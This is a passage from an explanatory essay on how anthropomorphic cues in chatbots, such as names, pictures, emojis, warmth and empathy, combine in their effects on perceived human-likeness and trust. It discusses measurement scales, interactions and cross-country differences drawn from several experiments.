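| Jamie | 2.97 | 4.17 | 1 | 2.7 |

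With the original numbers, the human identity raises the unemotional chatbot's mean by 0.99 but the emotional chatbot's by only 0.53. The renumbering stretches the upper part of the scale while keeping the four means in the same order, and the identity now adds exactly 1 in both cases. Michell's objection applies again here, because anyone who prefers the original numbers needs evidence that their spacing is right.

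If a cue raises the mean in one setting and lowers it in another, no renumbering of the scale that keeps the means in order can make the cue's effect the same in both. For two cues that are each either present or absent, this kind of reversal is the only interaction that survives every such renumbering. In designs with more levels, an interaction can also survive because the means fail the double cancellation test.

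The experiment's one reversal came when adding Jamie's name and picture to the chatbot with emotion and emojis lowered its mean from 4.49 to 4.25. The drop of 0.24 has a standard error of about 0.33, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of 0.9 to a rise of 0.4. This reversal is the part of the interaction that no rescaling could remove, but the evidence for it is the weakest.

Renumbering the individual ratings is still riskier than renumbering the means. It can change which of two means is higher, as it did for models P and Q, so even a reversal may disappear.

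*Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents*, an earlier study, reported that nonverbal cues made a chatbot seem less human-like on their own but more human-like alongside other cues. In Li and colleagues' experiment, however, emojis alone raised the mean by 0.69. Whether nonverbal cues need support from other cues evidently depends on the chatbot and the task.

#### Same cues, other outcomes

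The same eight versions gave different patterns for other outcomes:

| Outcome | Scale | No cues | Predicted with all three | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived human-likeness | 1–7 | 1.98 | 5.32 | 4.25 |
| Sympathy and similar feelings for the chatbot | 1–7 | 2.52 | 6.31 | 5.13 |
| Trying to imagine its situation | 1–5 | 2.67 | 4.25 | 3.70 |
| Willingness to help it | 1–5 | 3.70 | 3.95 | 4.27 |
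| Emotional support given to it | logarithm of a score from 1 to 9 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The first three outcomes are lower than predicted, and willingness to help is higher. A ceiling effect is more plausible for sympathy than for human-likeness, because its predicted score of 6.31 is close to the top of the scale. None of the interactions the researchers tested was significant at the 5% level.

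Whether cues seem to reinforce each other can depend on the scale used, as the results for emotional support show. Two raters coded how supportive people's messages to the chatbot were, and the researchers took logarithms of the scores because they varied more in some groups than in others. On the logarithmic scale, the three cues together had almost exactly the effect expected from the single cues. Converted back to the original scale, the typical score with all three cues was about 4.4, compared with an expected 3.8, so the cues seem to reinforce each other.

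Li and colleagues suggest that there may be a "tipping point" beyond which additional human-like features have a rapidly growing effect. They base this mainly on a three-way interaction for emotional support that narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.056). The interaction arises because, on the logarithmic scale they used, pairs of cues fell short of their predicted totals while all three together nearly reached theirs. For example, identity and emojis together reached 0.39 instead of 0.54. No combination had an effect greater than the sum of its parts. However, nine people who saw all three cues said they comforted the chatbot because it felt like a real human, a reason nobody in the other groups gave.

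### A name, a face and a way of talking

A larger experiment varied a similar set of cues in a financial adviser. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, showed 1,256 people a chatbot with either a computer image or a photo of a person, a code such as "bot#156" or the name "David", and machine-like or human-like communication. The human-like style included small talk and a friendly tone. Participants rated the adviser's human-likeness from 1 to 7:

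| Cue | Average effect on human-likeness | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like communication | +0.290 | 0.005 |
| Human photo | +0.204 | 0.050 |
| Human name | +0.007 | 0.934 |

Communication had the largest effect here, as emotional expression did in the image-labelling study. The name had no average effect, so Jamie's picture may have mattered more than the name in the study by Li and colleagues, who always changed the two together.

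The version with all three human-like cues scored 0.572 higher than the fully machine-like one, close to the 0.501 we get by adding the three average effects. But the version with David's name and photo and machine-like communication scored 0.078 *lower* than the fully machine-like one, even though the average effects of its cues add up to 0.211. Perhaps a human face makes stiff language more noticeable. The discrepancy could also be chance, because each version had only about 157 raters and a difference between two versions has a standard error of nearly 0.2.

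The researchers tested whether the cues interacted in their effect on trust but report no such test for human-likeness. No cue or combination of cues had a significant effect on trust. Differences between the eight versions accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in perceived human-likeness, far less than differences among people who saw the same version.

### More levels of each cue

Most factorial experiments only switch cues on and off. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) used three levels in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. They prompted Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, and 58 people tried all nine combinations. Another 57 tried nine combinations of cognitive empathy (understanding a feeling) and affective empathy (sharing it).

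On a seven-point scale of human-likeness, medium warmth scored 1.02 points higher than minimal warmth, and maximal warmth scored 1.31 points higher than minimal. The difference between medium and maximal was not significant. Both kinds of empathy also levelled off. However, the levels were set only by prompts, so the "maximal" replies may not have been much warmer or more empathetic than the "medium" ones.

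The researchers found no significant interaction between warmth and competence, or between the two kinds of empathy, for either human-likeness or trust. But if warmth and claimed feelings both contribute to a single impression of human-likeness, and that impression levels off, the second cue will add less than the first, even though neither changes how people read the other. The peak at moderate doses in the steering trials could have an even stronger effect, because an extra relational cue might improve a reserved chatbot but make an effusive one worse.

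A non-significant interaction is also weak evidence that the cues' effects add. In an experiment with two cues and equal groups, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of either cue's average effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself, and an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many.

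### The same cues in six countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test, in which 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted with GPT-4o in their own languages about everyday topics such as food. One factor, called design characteristics, combined a human name and icon, emojis, informal wording, and replies of varying speed and length. The other, called conversational sociability, combined warmth, empathy, personal follow-up questions and adaptation to the user's style.

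On a five-point scale of human-likeness, design characteristics alone added 0.204 and sociability alone added 0.181. Together they added 0.386, almost exactly the sum. The close match is partly luck, because the interaction has a standard error of about 0.1 and could plausibly be as large as either factor's own effect. The result suggests that the two factors add, but each combines several cues, and cues within the same factor, such as emojis and informal wording, could still be redundant. The experiment also provides little evidence about invented backstories, because the researchers prevented the chatbot from making deceptive claims about itself.

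The results varied by country:

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Human-likeness, both factors high | Significant increase in Brazil, Germany and the United States; no significant effect in Egypt, India or Japan |
| Brazil, more human-like versions | More engagement, more self-reported trust, and more people who saw the AI as a friend or wanted to use it again |
| Japan, design characteristics alone | Less self-reported trust, and fewer people who saw the AI as a friend or wanted to use it again |

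The first row is weaker evidence of cultural differences than it looks, because each version had only about 100 people per country. If the true effect were 0.386 everywhere and ratings varied equally in every country, samples of this size would give nonsignificant results in about two of the six countries on average, so three isn't surprising. The opposite results for Brazil and Japan suggest cultural differences more strongly, although Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country analyses exploratory and warn against firm conclusions about any one country.

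If the differences between the two countries hold up, a single set of cue weights can't predict how much users in both will trust a chatbot. Averaging across the countries would hide these differences. In the pooled sample, people playing a game with real stakes entrusted about as many points to the most human-like chatbot as to the least human-like one.

### Readers who weigh cues differently

People in the same country also respond to different features. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025) used 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model. Three researchers rated each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features, and 123 people in South Korea rated how conscious the AI seemed in each. The team then fitted a separate regression for each participant.

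The features significantly predicted the ratings of 82 of the 123 people. The AI seemed more conscious to 39 of these people when it reflected on itself, and to 35 when it expressed emotion. It seemed less conscious to 39 when it displayed knowledge. The researchers sorted people into seven groups by how they weighted the features. Fluent language made the AI seem more conscious to one group and less conscious to another, so a total score that gives fluency a fixed weight would be wrong for at least one of them.

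The seven groups need checking with new passages, because clustering can find groups even in noisy weights. The features also overlapped, though Kang and colleagues considered them independent enough because every variance inflation factor was below 10. At a factor of 10, the other seven features predict 90% of the variation in one feature, and the standard error of its weight is about three times what it would be if the features were unrelated. The same three people rated all eight features, so a halo effect could have added to the overlap. The regressions had no product terms, so they can't show whether self-reflection matters more in an emotional passage than in a factual one.

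### When to add cue scores

Adding or averaging scores is easiest to defend when they are repeated attempts to measure one thing. Kirk and colleagues averaged six sliders to measure the overall impression of relationship-seeking, which is reasonable as long as the sliders rise and fall together and the average isn't treated as a measure of any particular cue. Scores for warmth and invented backstory measure different things, and even if the two cues usually appeared together, that wouldn't show that they affect readers equally.

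A weighted sum can also roughly predict how people will react, but its accuracy depends on the weights. In the experiment with Jamie, weights taken from cues tested alone overpredict the mean for all three cues together by 1.07 points. With each cue's average effect across all eight versions as its weight, the predictions are off by at most 0.35 points. Researchers who want a simple sum should therefore estimate the weights from combinations like those real chatbots produce, then test the sum on new people. If its predictions are far off, they need a model with product terms. Such a model applies to only one outcome at a time. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, for example, maximal competence raised trust by 2.31 points over minimal competence but had no significant effect on human-likeness.

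A profile is better when researchers don't know how the scores will be used, or when a cue helps with one outcome or group of readers and hurts with another. AnthroBench reports its results as a profile, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues kept their ten ratings of human-like qualities separate.

Because cues interact, a model whose profile also scores higher than another's on one cue and the same on the rest may not seem more human-like to people. Suppose a regulator capped a weighted total of cue scores, using the single-cue effects from Li and colleagues' experiment as weights. A developer whose chatbot had all three cues could cut the total by 0.99 by renaming it from Jamie to "AI-Bot-002" and replacing its picture with one of a robot. But in the experiment, the chatbot without the human identity had a higher mean than the one with all three cues, 4.49 compared with 4.25.
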